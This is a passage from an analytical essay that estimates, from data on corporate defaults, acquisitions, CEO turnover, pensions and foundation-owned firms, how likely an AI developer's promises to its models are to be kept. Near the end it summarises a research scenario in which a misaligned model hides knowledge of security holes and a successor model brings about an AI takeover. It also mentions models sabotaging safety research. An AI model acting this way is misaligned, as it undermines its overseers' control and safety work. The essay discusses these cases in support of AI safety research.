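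A buyer that purchases a company's assets instead of the whole company takes what the contract lists, and usually isn't responsible for debts it didn't accept. Courts make exceptions, for example when the buyer is really the same business under a new name. A buyer could therefore take an AI developer's servers, brand and model weights without taking on the developer's promises to its models. The developer would still be bound by those promises, but it might have no money and no copy of the weights.

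Bankruptcy weakens even enforceable promises. Under Chapter 11, a company can ask the court to let it drop a contract that neither side has finished performing. The other side can claim damages, but usually has to share whatever is left with the other unsecured creditors. How much a creditor recovers depends heavily on whether it has security, a right to be paid first from particular assets. For example, when the Australian company AxsessToday defaulted in 2018, investors in its secured bonds recovered all their capital, while those in its unsecured bond recovered about 34% (Sheridan 2026, *Attempting to quantify the risk of bonds with credit ratings*). Money that a developer has already put in escrow for a model should be safer than an unsecured claim, because it generally no longer belongs to the developer.

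These rules protect only enforceable claims, and a public statement of intent to a model may not create any. Courts sometimes enforce a one-sided promise when somebody reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss, but that somebody must be a legal person, which a model is not. If nobody has a claim, the company that survives a merger inherits no obligation, and a bankruptcy court has nobody to compensate. The contracts with trusted people that Nardo proposed would pass to the surviving company, because those people would hold the claims.

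### How often companies fail to pay their debts

Companies default on their debts far less often than they change owners or leaders. S&P Global's *2024 Annual Global Corporate Default and Rating Transition Study* (2025) covers companies worldwide that the agency rated between 1981 and 2024, including about 6,800 at the start of 2024. A rating is the agency's opinion of how likely a company is to pay its debts. The highest rating is AAA, ratings in the BBB category or above are investment grade, and lower ones are speculative grade.

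| Rating at the start | Defaulted within 10 years | Within 15 years | Within 20 years (extrapolated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All investment grade | 1.7% | 2.4% | 3.1% |
| A | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| BBB | 2.9% | 4.0% | 5.2% |
| BB | 10.4% | 13.1% | 15.7% |
| B | 22.0% | 25.1% | 28.2% |
| CCC or lower | 50.4% | 52.3% | 54.2% |

The agency's figures stop at fifteen years. The last column assumes that companies keep defaulting at the average pace of the previous five years.

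Investment-grade companies' ten-year default rate of 1.7% is about 0.17% a year. US listed companies are acquired about 27 times as often, at 4.6% a year, and large US companies change their chief executive about 70 times as often, at 12%. Even companies rated B were less likely to default within ten years (22%) than the average listed company was to be acquired (33%). Many listed companies have no rating, so the groups differ, but the gap is too large for that to explain it.

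The ratings data also show that companies often stop being rated without defaulting. After seven years, about 2% of companies rated BBB had defaulted, but 31% no longer had a rating, usually because they had repaid their bonds or another company had bought them.

Companies pay their debts largely because default is expensive. Creditors can sue, seize assets or force a bankruptcy, and a company that has defaulted finds it harder to borrow again. A developer that deleted an old model would face none of these penalties, although the damage to its reputation might have a similar effect if the public or later models cared. The default rates are therefore good evidence about whether a developer would keep a signed contract to pay a foundation, but weak evidence about whether it would keep a voluntary commitment to store weights.

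A company can also break a promise to its creditors without disappearing. In 2024, 59% of defaults were distressed exchanges, in which creditors of a struggling company accept new terms worth much less than the original ones. According to S&P Global, this is partly because investment firms want to reduce the debts of companies they own without losing control of them. Bondholders can at least bargain over the new terms, but a model would need somebody to bargain for it, such as the trustees in Redwood Research's proposal.

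Newer figures don't change this conclusion. Defaults fell by 19% in 2025, according to S&P Global's *Defaults Down, Credit Quality Up*. Sheridan reports that no company with an investment-grade rating defaulted that year. *Global Cumulative Default Rate Study* (2026), from the competing rating agency KBRA, found that speculative-grade ratings had a ten-year default rate nearly 18 times that of investment-grade ratings between 2011 and 2025.

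A strong credit rating becomes less informative over time. Eight companies that began with the top rating have defaulted since 1981, including General Motors, Eastman Kodak and Macy's. On average, they defaulted 18 years after their first rating, so a developer's rating in 2026 would be better evidence about its risk of default in 2036 than in 2056.

### Company pensions

A pension promise can last sixty years or more, from a worker's first years at a company to the death of a surviving spouse. In the United States, these promises were unreliable until the federal government began to insure them.

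The best-known failure was at Studebaker, one of the few car makers to survive the industry's shakeout. In December 1963 it closed its main factory in South Bend, Indiana. Under its pension plan, as under most at the time, Studebaker owed workers only what the pension fund could pay, and the fund held too little. Retirees and workers aged 60 or over received their full pensions. About 4,000 younger workers who had earned pensions received roughly 15% of their value, and thousands of others received nothing. These workers lost out even though the company survived and went on making cars in Canada until 1966.

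The case helped persuade Congress to pass a law in 1974 that requires companies to set aside money for the pensions they promise. The law also created a federal insurer, the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC), which takes over plans that end without enough money. By the end of September 2025 it had taken over, or was about to take over, 5,171 single-employer plans, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). These plans were paying monthly pensions to 908,651 people. PBGC's *2025 Actuarial Report* values future payments to about 1.16 million people in 5,082 terminated plans at $67.9 billion.

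The insurer took over 31 single-employer plans in the 2025 financial year, out of about 22,200 that it insured. That is 0.14%, close to the yearly default rate of investment-grade companies. But 2025 was well below average, as the insurer has taken over 5,171 plans since 1974, or about 100 a year.

The insurer pays benefits only "up to the maximum guaranteed benefit set by law", so people with large pensions can lose part of them. United Airlines ended four pension plans in 2005, during its bankruptcy. It had promised about $17 billion in benefits, but the plans held about $7 billion. The insurer covered about $6.6 billion of the gap, and workers and retirees lost about $3.2 billion, nearly a fifth of what United had promised. United left bankruptcy in 2006, so a count of surviving companies would include it even though it had broken one of its largest promises.

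Katalina Hernandez asks whether deals with AIs need compulsory insurance or escrow. US pensions offer a partial answer, because they now have both. Each plan holds its money in a fund separate from the sponsoring company's own, and the company pays insurance premiums. The basic premium is $111 a year per member (Congressional Research Service, June 2026). Companies with underfunded plans also pay $52 a year for every $1,000 of the shortfall, up to $751 per member. Until a company reaches that limit, it therefore pays 5.2% a year on the shortfall, which gives it a reason to fill the gap.

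A similar arrangement could protect a delayed payment to a model. It would do less for stored weights, because an insurer can't recreate deleted files. The nearest equivalent for weights would be a second copy held by another organisation, with money to pay for its storage.

### Companies that foundations own

An industrial foundation is a nonprofit that owns a business, usually with the main purpose of preserving it. Bosch in Germany and Rolex in Switzerland have such owners, but the form is most common in Denmark. A founder gives the foundation shares in the company and cannot take them back. The foundation has no shareholders of its own who could demand dividends or profit from a sale, and it can't dissolve itself while its purpose remains valid, unless it goes bankrupt.

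*Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compares 394 Danish companies owned by such foundations with about 50,000 other companies from 2003 to 2012. It leaves out financial companies and those with assets of less than a million kroner (about €130,000). The foundation-owned companies were much larger, averaging 817 employees against 38, so the paper adjusts for size as well as profits and industry. It also separately compares them with companies in which a family held at least 5%.

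| Measure | Foundation-owned | Other companies | Adjusted difference from all others | Adjusted difference from family companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in the largest owner's stake (standard deviation, percentage points) | 11.6 | 15.0 | 3.5 lower | 2.6 lower |
| Closed or merged into another company | 1.5% | 2.8% | Odds 36% lower | No significant difference |
| Top managers who left, per company per year | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 fewer | 0.03 fewer |
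| Share of assets financed by equity instead of debt | 52% | 42% | 11 points higher | 6 points higher |

The paper describes the 1.5% and 2.8% as shares for the whole period, but they are almost certainly yearly rates, because its data have a separate entry for each company in each year. At those rates, 86% of foundation-owned companies would last ten years and 64% would last thirty, compared with 75% and 43% of other companies. Among companies with at least 100 employees, which are more relevant to an AI developer, foundation ownership lowered the odds of closing or merging by 58%.

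Foundation-owned companies lost more managers in total only because they had more of them. Allowing for that, their managers generally stayed longer. In the year after a loss, however, they were slightly more likely to leave than managers at other companies, and clearly more likely to leave than those at family companies. Thomsen and colleagues suggest that owners who manage their own company find it hard to replace themselves or their relatives, while a foundation's board can act quickly. A promise made by a foundation-owned company may therefore still pass to a new manager after a bad year.

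#### Cause or choice

In the paper, 30% of foundation-owned companies survived beyond 40 years, compared with 10% of other companies. Much of this difference may come from which companies end up with foundations. Founders who set up a foundation typically do so about thirty years after starting the company, often because no heir can or wants to take over. Companies that failed before then never became foundation-owned.

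To reduce this problem, Thomsen and colleagues looked only at companies that had reached age 30. By age 60, 30% of the foundation-owned companies had gone, compared with 80% of the others. This comparison is fairer, but the 80% looks too high, because only about 57% would have gone at the 2.8% yearly rate from the same study. The yearly rates are probably more reliable, because the researchers followed those companies from 2003 whether or not they later failed.

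Those rates don't prove that foundations make companies last. Founders may choose a foundation for companies that are already profitable and carefully run. A company also needs enough money of its own for the arrangement to work, because foundations are reluctant to sell shares to outsiders. The researchers think such selection very likely affects their results, and they leave the question of cause open. The odds of closing or merging were 29% lower for foundation-owned companies than for family ones, but the margin of error is wide enough that there may be no difference. Any committed long-term owner might have much the same effect.

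The study also has a possible conflict of interest. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) disclosed in *Corrigendum* that nine industrial foundations had helped to fund the project, which the original paper had not mentioned. The funding doesn't make the figures wrong, but it is a reason to want a study by researchers without it. A better test would compare similar companies whose founders died at about the same time, some leaving their shares to a foundation and others to their children.

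Foundations probably do make ownership more stable, because a foundation whose charter requires it to keep a company has little reason to sell, and nobody can buy the foundation. The evidence that foundation ownership prevents business failure is weaker, although these companies have less debt, which plausibly helps them survive.

#### Foundations and promises that no court enforces

Thomsen and colleagues argue that stable owners make unwritten promises more believable. Employees may work harder for a company if they trust it to keep them on in bad times, even when dismissing them would raise profits. An owner that expects to keep the company for decades has more to lose by breaking that trust. If this argument is right, stable ownership should also help a model that has no enforceable claim.

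The paper's closest test of this argument found no effect. It used an index that combines changes in the number of employees, changes in average pay and cuts in staff. Foundation-owned companies scored about the same as other companies overall, other large companies and family companies. The index is only a rough measure of how well a company keeps its word to employees, but the result doesn't support the idea that foundation ownership makes a company keep promises it could legally break.

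AI developers also differ from these Danish companies, so the Danish survival rates may not apply to them. OpenAI's foundation owns only a minority of the company, and Anthropic's trust has no financial stake in Anthropic. Both developers have relied on outside investors, whereas foundation-owned companies mostly grow by reinvesting their profits.

A foundation could be more useful to a model if it made the promise itself than if it owned the developer. A charter that requires a foundation to preserve a company doesn't require it to preserve that company's old models. But a developer could give copies of the weights, and enough money to store them, to a separate foundation whose chartered purpose was to keep them. The developer's later owners and chief executives would then have no say over those copies.

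## The chance of a committed promisor after ten and thirty years

Anthropic's promise to keep old models' weights is probably not enforceable in court, so whether it is kept depends on who runs the company and what they want. Suppose a developer loses its independence as often as an average listed company and changes its chief executive as often as a large one. The chance that a promise it made in 2026 still has a committed promisor is roughly 46% in 2036 and 25% in 2056. Both figures include an assumption about how willing the people in charge by then would be to keep the promise.

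### How the rates compare

*Impediments to the Schumpeterian Process in the Replacement of Large Firms* (Faccio and McConnell, 2020) examines the 20 largest companies in each of up to 75 countries. Of the companies in their country's top 20 in about 1910, 13.6% were still there in 2018. The share was 25.0% for the top 20 companies of 1980 and 43.8% for those of 2000.

The table gives a yearly rate for every group. The shares for new workplaces, and the thirty-year share for older ones, come from records. Nearly all the other shares rest on the assumption that the rate stays constant.

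| Group | What counts as an ending | Yearly rate | Left after 10 years | Left after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New US workplaces | Closure | 20% at first, 4% after 20 years | 34% | 13% |
| US workplaces at least a year old | Closure | 5.2% | 59% | About 25% |
| North American listed companies | No more sales reports | 5.8% | 56% | 18% |
| US listed companies | End of trading on an exchange | 7.9% | 44% | 8% |
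| Each country's 20 largest companies | Fall from the top 20 | 1.8% to 4.6% | 63% to 83% | 25% to 57% |
| American industrial giants of 1955 | Fall from the *Fortune* list | 2.5% | 78% | 48% |
| Industrial giants of 1912, after 1960 | Acquisition | 1.3% | 88% | 67% |
| Danish foundation-owned companies | Closure or merger | 1.5% | 86% | 64% |
| Leading early American car makers | End of car production | 2.4% or more | 79% or less | 49% or less |
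| All American car makers, 1900–1909 | End of car production | 15% | 20% | 0.8% |
| Internet companies, 2000–2004 | End of the service | 14% | 22% | 1% |
| AI developers since 2023 | Sale, completed or agreed | 3.6% | 70% | 34% |
| AI developers since 2023 | Sale, or a deal like Inflection's | 16% | 20% | 0.8% |
| S&P 500 chief executives | Loss of the job | 12% | 28% | 2% |
| Founders of listed technology companies with super-voting shares | Loss of the job | 2.5% | 78% | 47% |
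| Founders of start-ups | Loss of the job | 15% to 20% | 11% to 20% | Under 1% |
| First chief executives of AI developers | Loss of the job | 23% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Companies with investment-grade ratings | Default on debt | 0.17% | 98% | 95% |

Company exit rates vary widely overall but are similar within each type of company. Established workplaces and listed companies disappear at about 5% to 8% a year, although the two sets of records have little in common. Companies leave new industries at about 15% a year, as carmakers did in 1905 and website companies did in 2002. The rate for AI developers is also about 15% if deals like Inflection's are counted as exits. Very large companies lose their place among the largest, or their independence, at rates mostly between 1% and 5% a year.

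Much of the remaining difference between the rates comes from what counts as an ending. The two rates for AI developers, 3.6% and 16%, for example, cover the same companies over the same few years. Similarly, the largest companies of 1912 dropped out of the world's top 100 more than twice as fast as they lost their independence. For a promise to a model, whether a company stays independent usually matters more than whether it keeps its rank, so the rates for country leaders and for the *Fortune* list are probably too high.

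Size also matters, since the giant companies of 1912 disappeared far more slowly than ordinary listed companies. Age has a less consistent effect. As they get older, new workplaces become much less likely to close, listed companies become only slightly less likely to disappear, and chief executives become more likely to leave.

The length of a study can also change the result. Faccio and McConnell's figures imply a yearly loss of 4.6% since 2000, 3.6% since 1980 and 1.8% since about 1910, perhaps because the weakest companies in any group drop out early, leaving a safer group. But the three groups started in different decades, so turnover may also have sped up.

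### Which companies a large AI developer resembles

The main reason to compare OpenAI and Anthropic with industrial giants is that a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars has few possible buyers and can lose most of its value before it fails. Size seems to help even among these giants. Faccio and McConnell found that an increase of one standard deviation in a company's equity in about 1910 raised its chance of still being in its country's top 20 a century later from 13.6% to 20.5%.

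This seems to contradict Kay, who thinks size stops helping once a company is as large as the average listed one. But a company that starts far above the cut-off for the top 20 can shrink a great deal before it drops out, so the result may show only that very large companies take longer to leave the top 20. That is weaker evidence about whether they survive.

Companies that had a member of parliament or government among their directors or officers in about 1910 were also 11.5 percentage points more likely to stay in the top 20. These political connections helped less in countries open to foreign trade and capital, so part of the advantage probably came from rules that kept competitors out. If governments restricted who may train large AI models, existing developers could gain similar protection.

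The giants of 1912 are also more like AI developers than their age suggests. Hannah (1997), in *Marshalls Trees and the Global Forest*, reports that half of them were in industries that were new at the time, and that these did better on average than the giants of old industries. But outcomes varied more within industries than between them. In electrical manufacturing, one of the most promising industries of 1912, about three in five of the giants grew faster than the stock market. Relative to the stock market, however, Westinghouse ended up at 0.7 times its 1912 value and AEG at 0.3 times. Hannah concludes that no simple formula can predict which companies will succeed in the long run.

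The argument for comparing AI developers with young companies in a new industry, rather than with the giants of 1912, is that those giants were much older and had already survived a shakeout. OpenAI and Anthropic still depend on revenue growing fast enough to pay for enormous amounts of computing power. A high valuation does not guarantee success either, as Inflection's case shows.

Most companies in the new-industry records were tiny, which weakens this comparison. The leading car makers of the 1910s are a closer match for AI developers than either group, because they were already large while their industry was young. Their rate, based on only 17 companies, was at least 2.4% a year, which is higher than that of the 1912 giants but far below that of car makers in general. Ma and colleagues suggest that the long dominance of manufacturers from around 1900 may have resulted from a shakeout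 across all of manufacturing. If so, the young companies and the giants are partly the same companies at different ages, and an AI developer that survives the next decade or two may move from the first group to the second.

The right comparison depends on the developer. Google was already a very large company before it became a leading AI developer, so a rate of 1% to 2.5% suits it. Smaller developers such as Cohere are more like ordinary companies in a new industry. For OpenAI and Anthropic, 2% to 10% covers most of the plausible range. The 5.8% that Daepp and colleagues measured is a useful middle value because it comes from more than 26,000 companies, but the true rate for these two developers is more likely to be below it than above it.

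### Owners and chief executives together

Suppose a developer loses its independence at a rate of 5.8% a year and, while independent, has a 12% chance each year of changing its chief executive. The chance that it is still independent after ten years is exp(−0.058 × 10), or 56%. The chance that the same chief executive is still in charge is 0.88^10, or 28%. If the two are unrelated, the chance of both is 0.56 × 0.28, or 16%. After thirty years, the separate chances are 18% and 2%, and the chance of both is 0.4%.

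The next table repeats the calculation for other rates. Each cell gives the chance after ten years and then after thirty. The 6% rate of chief executive turnover represents an unusually secure founder. It lies between the 2.5% for founders of listed technology companies with super-voting shares and the 10.1% for venture-backed companies with such shares.

| Yearly loss of independence | Independent | Independent, same leader (12% turnover) | Independent, same leader (6% turnover) |
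|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82%, 55% | 23%, 1.2% | 44%, 9% |
| 5.8% | 56%, 18% | 16%, 0.4% | 30%, 2.7% |
| 10% | 37%, 5% | 10%, 0.1% | 20%, 0.8% |

A developer is more likely than not to lose its independence or its leader within ten years, even if its founder is secure in the job and its risk of takeover is as low as a very large company's. A thirty-year promise that relies on one person's commitment will therefore very likely outlast that person's time in charge.

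The multiplication probably gives too low a figure, because poor results make both a sale and a change of chief executive more likely, so a company that avoids one tends to avoid the other. The 12% turnover rate leaves out most departures that takeovers cause, so the multiplication doesn't count those twice. The true ten-year chance could be anywhere from 16% to 28%, where 28% is the chance that the chief executive lasts, leaving sales aside. Kaplan and Minton's turnover rate, which includes takeovers, implies 20%.

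### Adding willingness

A promise can survive a change of leader or owner, and it can fail without one. To allow for both, give each possible state of the company a weight, which is the chance that whoever is in charge would still keep the promise. The chance of a committed promisor is then

P = 0.9·I·L + 0.6·I·(1 − L) + 0.3·a·(1 − I).

Here, *I* is the chance that the company is still independent, *L* is the chance that it still has the same chief executive, and *a* is the share of endings that are acquisitions. In Mauboussin and Callahan's count of delistings, that share is 58%. The other 42% count as "gone" and have a weight of zero.

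The weights are assumptions. The same leader gets 0.9 instead of 1 because leaders sometimes abandon their own commitments, as Google's did with its pledge on weapons. A new leader gets 0.6 because successors leave most decisions alone but reverse unprofitable ones more often than the people who made them do. A buyer gets 0.3 because it may have its own models and no legal duty to keep a voluntary promise.

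| State of the company | Weight | Chance after 10 years | Adds to P | Chance after 30 years | Adds to P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, same leader | 0.9 | 16% | 14.0 points | 0.4% | 0.3 points |
| Independent, new leader | 0.6 | 40% | 24.2 points | 17% | 10.3 points |
| Acquired | 0.3 | 26% | 7.7 points | 48% | 14.3 points |
| Gone | 0 | 18% | 0 points | 35% | 0 points |
| Total | | 100% | 46% | 100% | 25% |

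After thirty years, more than half of the 25% comes from companies that have been acquired. That share is probably too high, because the calculation leaves out the chance that the buyer later fails or is sold. On the other hand, some of the companies counted as gone have only lost their stock exchange listing and could still keep a promise.

The share of acquisitions affects the results less than one might expect. If it were 45%, the share that Daepp and colleagues could identify as mergers, the chance of a committed promisor would be 44% after ten years and 22% after thirty.

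The weights matter more. The next table changes one at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Weight changed | Range | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same leader | 0.6 to 1 | 41% to 47% | 25% |
| New leader | 0.3 to 0.9 | 34% to 58% | 20% to 30% |
| Acquired | 0 to 0.6 | 38% to 54% | 11% to 39% |
| Gone | 0 to 0.3 | 46% to 51% | 25% to 35% |

The weight for a new leader affects the ten-year result most, so a developer that wants to make a ten-year promise more credible should concentrate on binding its next chief executives. The weight for a buyer affects the thirty-year result most, so for a thirty-year promise the developer should concentrate on binding a future buyer. The current leader's sincerity has almost no effect on the thirty-year result, because that person will almost certainly have left by then.

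The company's own rates also change the result:

| Loss of independence and chief executive turnover | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% and 12% | 59% | 41% |
| 2% and 6% | 66% | 43% |
| 5.8% and 12% | 46% | 25% |
| 5.8% and 6% | 50% | 26% |
| 10% and 12% | 36% | 20% |

If a developer also resembled the 1912 giants after 1960 in that it could end only by being acquired, the first row would rise to 61% after ten years and 47% after thirty.

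An enforceable contract could raise the chance of a committed promisor more than making the company safer would. Suppose a developer signs a contract with people the model trusts, and any buyer of the company would inherit that contract. Reasonable weights might then be 0.95 for any leader of the independent company and 0.9 for a buyer. At the central rates of 5.8% and 12%, the chance of a committed promisor would be 76% after ten years and 60% after thirty. Without a contract, the chance would be only 59% and 41%, even if the loss of independence were cut to 2%.

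### Uncertainty about the rate

Nobody knows which hazard rate applies to a particular developer. Suppose 2% and 10% a year are equally likely. The developer would have a 55% chance of staying independent for thirty years at 2% and a 5% chance at 10%, so its overall chance is the average of the two, 30%. Averaging the hazard rates to 6% instead would give 17%, which is too low.

The two methods differ because each further rise in the hazard rate reduces the chance of survival by less. Lowering the rate from 6% to 2% adds 38 percentage points to the thirty-year chance, while raising it from 6% to 10% subtracts only 12. Uncertainty about the rate therefore raises the average chance of survival. Over ten years the effect is small, an increase from 55% to 59%.

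The calculation is the same as for a mixed group of safe and risky companies, but here it describes one company whose risk is unknown, so its survival is evidence about that risk. If the developer is still independent in 2036, the chance that its rate was 2% all along rises from 50% to 69%. Its chance of staying independent for another twenty years is then 50%, compared with 30% for a company with a known rate of 6%.

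With the same weights for willingness, if the rate is equally likely to be 2% or 10%, the chance of a committed promisor is 48% after ten years and 30% after thirty. If the rate is certain to be 6%, the chances are 45% and 25%. Using a single middle rate for a long promise therefore tends to give too pessimistic an estimate.

### Whether past rates will hold

AI might change how long companies last. It could shorten their lives by making it easier to start a competitor or copy a product, or lengthen them if the leading developers use their own models to stay ahead.

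The rate at which companies disappear has changed before, though probably by less than Reeves and Pueschel reported. Mauboussin and Callahan present data on nearly 23,000 companies that have traded in the United States since 1926, a period that includes the spread of television, computers and the internet. The ages at which these companies left the market fit a constant hazard extremely well. But the data pool all the decades, so changes that cancelled each other out might not show up.

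If AI doubled the 5.8% rate, the chance of independence would fall from 56% to 31% after ten years and from 18% to 3% after thirty. If AI halved the rate, the chance would rise to 75% after ten years and 42% after thirty. The chance of a committed promisor would change less, because some buyers would keep the promise. It would be 33% after ten years and 19% after thirty if the rate doubled, and 56% and 36% if it halved. A more radical change, such as governments taking over the largest developers, would make company statistics a poor guide.

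Another objection is that companies do not disappear independently of each other. Daepp and colleagues found that the number of deaths varied greatly from year to year, partly with the economy, but the method behind their 5.8% treats companies' fates as independent. The average can still be right, but data on 26,000 companies that went through the same few recessions are weaker evidence about the next thirty years than data on 26,000 unrelated companies would be.

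Shared risks matter most to a model that holds promises from several developers. Suppose five developers each have a 30% chance of staying independent for thirty years. If their outcomes are unrelated, the chance that at least one does is 83%. Now suppose they all face the same unknown yearly rate of losing independence, equally likely to be 2% or 10%. Each still has a 30% chance, but the chance that at least one lasts falls to 60%, because conditions that hurt one, such as a collapse in AI investment, could hurt them all.

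### Promises that end within a few years

For some promises, the relevant period may be much shorter than ten years. Redwood Research illustrates its proposal with a story set in 2028. In March, an AI company is using a misaligned model that knows of security holes but is too weak to seize control. In December, the company deploys a more capable successor, which eventually leads to an AI takeover. The company has nine months in which the first model's help could prevent the takeover.

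If the company also pays within a short time, the promise is much safer:

| Years after the promise | Independent | Independent, same leader | Committed promisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89% | 69% | 76% |
| 5 | 75% | 39% | 61% |
| 10 | 56% | 16% | 46% |
| 30 | 18% | 0.4% | 25% |

A two-year promise has a 76% chance of being kept, about the same as a ten-year promise under an enforceable contract. That estimate may be too low, because it assumes a 10% chance that the same leader breaks the promise, which is more plausible over ten years than over two. If that leader were certain to keep it, the chance would be 83%.

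Short deals are also cheaper. An AI that weighs payments only by their probability would want about 1.3 times as much for a two-year promise as for a guaranteed payment, 2.2 times as much for a ten-year promise and four times as much for a thirty-year one. Redwood Research recommends building a record of kept promises by paying immediately whenever a model can show straight away that a deal has improved its behaviour.

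Some things a developer wants to buy from a model don't suit a short deal. Engineers can confirm a security hole as soon as a model points it out, but they may need years to tell whether a model has stopped sabotaging safety research. That delay is why Redwood Research's proposal includes an escrow, though waiting for payment suits only AIs that don't heavily discount the future.

A developer could compromise by paying in stages as it verifies the work. If it promised half the money after two years and half after ten, the model could expect to receive about 61% of the total. Receiving the first payment would also give the model a reason to trust that the developer would make the second.

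Two years may not be a safe period if AI speeds up business as well as research. If developers went through ten years' worth of takeovers and leadership changes in two, the chance of a committed promisor after two years would be 46% instead of 76%.

Some promises can't be short. A developer that stored a retired model's weights for two years and then deleted them would have kept a two-year promise, but nobody could run the model again. Renewing the promise every two years would not solve the problem, because somebody would have to be willing to renew it each time. The chance that this happens for thirty years is no better than the chance that a thirty-year promise lasts.

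A developer can quickly give copies of the weights, and money to store them, to an outside foundation. The foundation also has to last for thirty years, but several organisations can each hold a complete copy, and only one of them needs to keep its promise. If each had a 25% chance of doing so for thirty years, independently of the others, the weights would have a 44% chance of surviving with two organisations and a 68% chance with four.
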